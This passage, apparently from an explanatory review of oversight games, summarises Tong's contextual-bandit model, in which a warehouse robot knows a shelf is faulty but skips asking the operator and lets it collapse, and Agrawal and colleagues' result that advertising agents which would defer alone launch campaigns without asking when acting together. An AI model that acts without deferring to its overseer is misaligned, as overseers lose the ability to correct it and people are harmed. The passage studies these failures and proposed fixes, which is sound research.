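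The paper's first theorem is that if R gains by acting instead of asking, H cannot lose. The proof requires that the two players' interests be linked in a particular way and that H not benefit privately from being asked. With a shared reward, the result is immediate, because R's gain is H's gain. The guarantee depends on how complete the designers' list of unsafe actions is. If the list leaves out a danger, R has no reason to ask about it, much as a robot in the off-switch game has no reason to ask about a harm it considers impossible.

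### A question as a warning

*A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (Tong, 2026) combines this idea with private information on both sides. It uses a contextual bandit, a repeated decision problem in which an action doesn't change the physical situation in the next round. This keeps the mathematics simple.

In Tong's example, a warehouse robot plans to take an item quickly from a high shelf. Its sensors show that the shelf is about to collapse, which the operator can't see from the floor. The retrieval is worth +430 to her if the shelf is sound and −840 if it is not. She thinks there is a 30% chance of a fault, so the retrieval looks worth 49 on average. The robot isn't sure what she cares about. It thinks there is a 50% chance that she has these values and a 50% chance that she would not want to stop the retrieval even if the shelf were faulty.

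A question costs 100 and overseeing costs nothing. Suppose that the robot asks only when it has found a fault, and that the operator understands this. A question then costs 100 for certain and saves 840 if she is the kind who would object. The robot should ask if the probability that she would object is above

100/840 ≈ 12%

This condition doesn't include the chance of a fault, because the robot already knows about the fault and reveals it to the operator by asking. At 50%, asking gains 320 on average when the shelf is faulty.

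The result is very different if she treats the question as a routine request. She then relies on her original estimate of a 30% chance of a fault. She would step in only if that chance were above 430/1270, or about 34%, so she lets the retrieval go ahead. The robot knows that the accident is coming and, like her, wants to avoid it. But it foresees that she would not step in, so it saves the cost of asking and brings down the shelf.

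Here the robot's doubt about whether the operator would object, and her failure to treat a question as evidence, take the place of β. Tong suggests designing the interface so that questions are credible, or rare enough to be informative. In this example they needn't be very rare. If the robot asked about every faulty shelf and fewer than 84% of the sound ones, an operator who understood the pattern would still stop the retrieval.

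Over repeated rounds, she can also learn from the accidents. A faulty shelf makes the stack topple or the item fall in 90% of retrievals, and either accident proves that something is wrong. In the other 10%, the pick looks normal, but even that outcome is twice as likely with a faulty shelf and would raise her estimate from 30% to 46%. After one harmful retrieval, she would therefore always be ready to step in.

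Tong also considers a robot that asks before every faulty retrieval, knowing that the operator will respond only from the next round on. This is better than never asking if the probability that she would object is above 12% divided by the discount factor, the weight the team gives to a payoff one round later. But never asking is a weak alternative here, because in the warehouse the first retrieval goes wrong under either policy and she learns enough from it to intervene next time. Asking before the first retrieval therefore adds little.

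### Several robots, one human

Agrawal and colleagues ask whether robots that would each defer when alone also defer when they work side by side. The robots choose simultaneously whether to act, defer or shut themselves down, and one Boltzmann-rational H decides for those that defer.

If total utility is the sum of the utilities of the robots' actions, each robot contributes the same amount whatever the others do, so its comparison between acting and deferring doesn't change. Agrawal and colleagues prove this for two robots and note that it extends to any number. The result holds for any beliefs, even if the robots' beliefs differ.

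Their example of failure is a firm with two advertising campaigns, each run by its own agent under one marketing manager with β = 1. Each agent believes its own campaign is worth 0.48 on average and the other's −0.48, with σ = 1 for both. If both campaigns run, they share a budget, and the firm earns 0.4 times the value of the first plus 0.6 times the value of the second. Each agent would defer if the other campaign were switched off, since 0.48 is just below the limit of 0.5.

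The table shows what the agents expect when both are active, with agent 1's figure first. (Scrapping its own campaign is worse for either agent in all these cases.)

| | Agent 2 acts | Agent 2 defers |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 acts | −0.10, 0.10 | 0.41, 0.03 |
| Agent 1 defers | −0.18, 0.39 | 0.39, 0.40 |

If both agents defer, agent 1 expects 0.39, but it would expect 0.41 from launching its campaign. If agent 1 launches, agent 2 expects 0.03 from deferring and 0.10 from launching, so it launches too. By their own estimates, both end up worse off than if both had deferred. Each launches because it expects the other's campaign to lose money, and the manager might run only that campaign if it defers.

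The threshold formula still works if one applies it to what a robot's action adds to the result. Agrawal and colleagues call this the marginal contribution principle. When agent 2 launches, agent 1's campaign changes the firm's profit by 0.4 times the difference between the two campaigns' values. By agent 1's beliefs, that contribution has a mean of 0.384 and a variance of 0.32, so the noise threshold is

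0.32/(2 × 0.384) ≈ 0.42

Alone, agent 1 would defer to a manager with a β of up to 1.04. Adding the other agent stops it from deferring to a manager whose β is 1.

A small bonus for running both actions can have the same effect. Suppose an agent's action has μ = 0.4 and σ = 1, and the two actions together are worth 0.15 more than the sum of their separate values. If the other agent acts, this agent's contribution has a mean of 0.55, which is above the limit of 0.5, so it stops deferring. Conversely, an agent with μ = 0.6 would act alone, but would defer if the two actions interfered with each other and reduced their combined value by 0.15.

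Agrawal and colleagues describe the additive case as "knife-edge", meaning that slight departures from it break the result. This is true for agents near their threshold, like those in both examples. An agent with μ = 0.1 would keep deferring until the bonus exceeded 0.4, so the result survives larger departures when agents are far from their threshold. The failure also requires human noise, because a perfectly rational manager would always choose the best available combination and neither agent could lose by leaving the choice to her.

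The model leaves out communication between the agents, sequential moves and learning from one another, any of which might help or hurt. Agrawal and colleagues suggest designing systems so that utilities approximately add up, or rewarding agents so that they take account of their effects on each other. In the advertising example, giving each campaign its own budget might make the profits add up, in which case both agents would ask the manager before launching.
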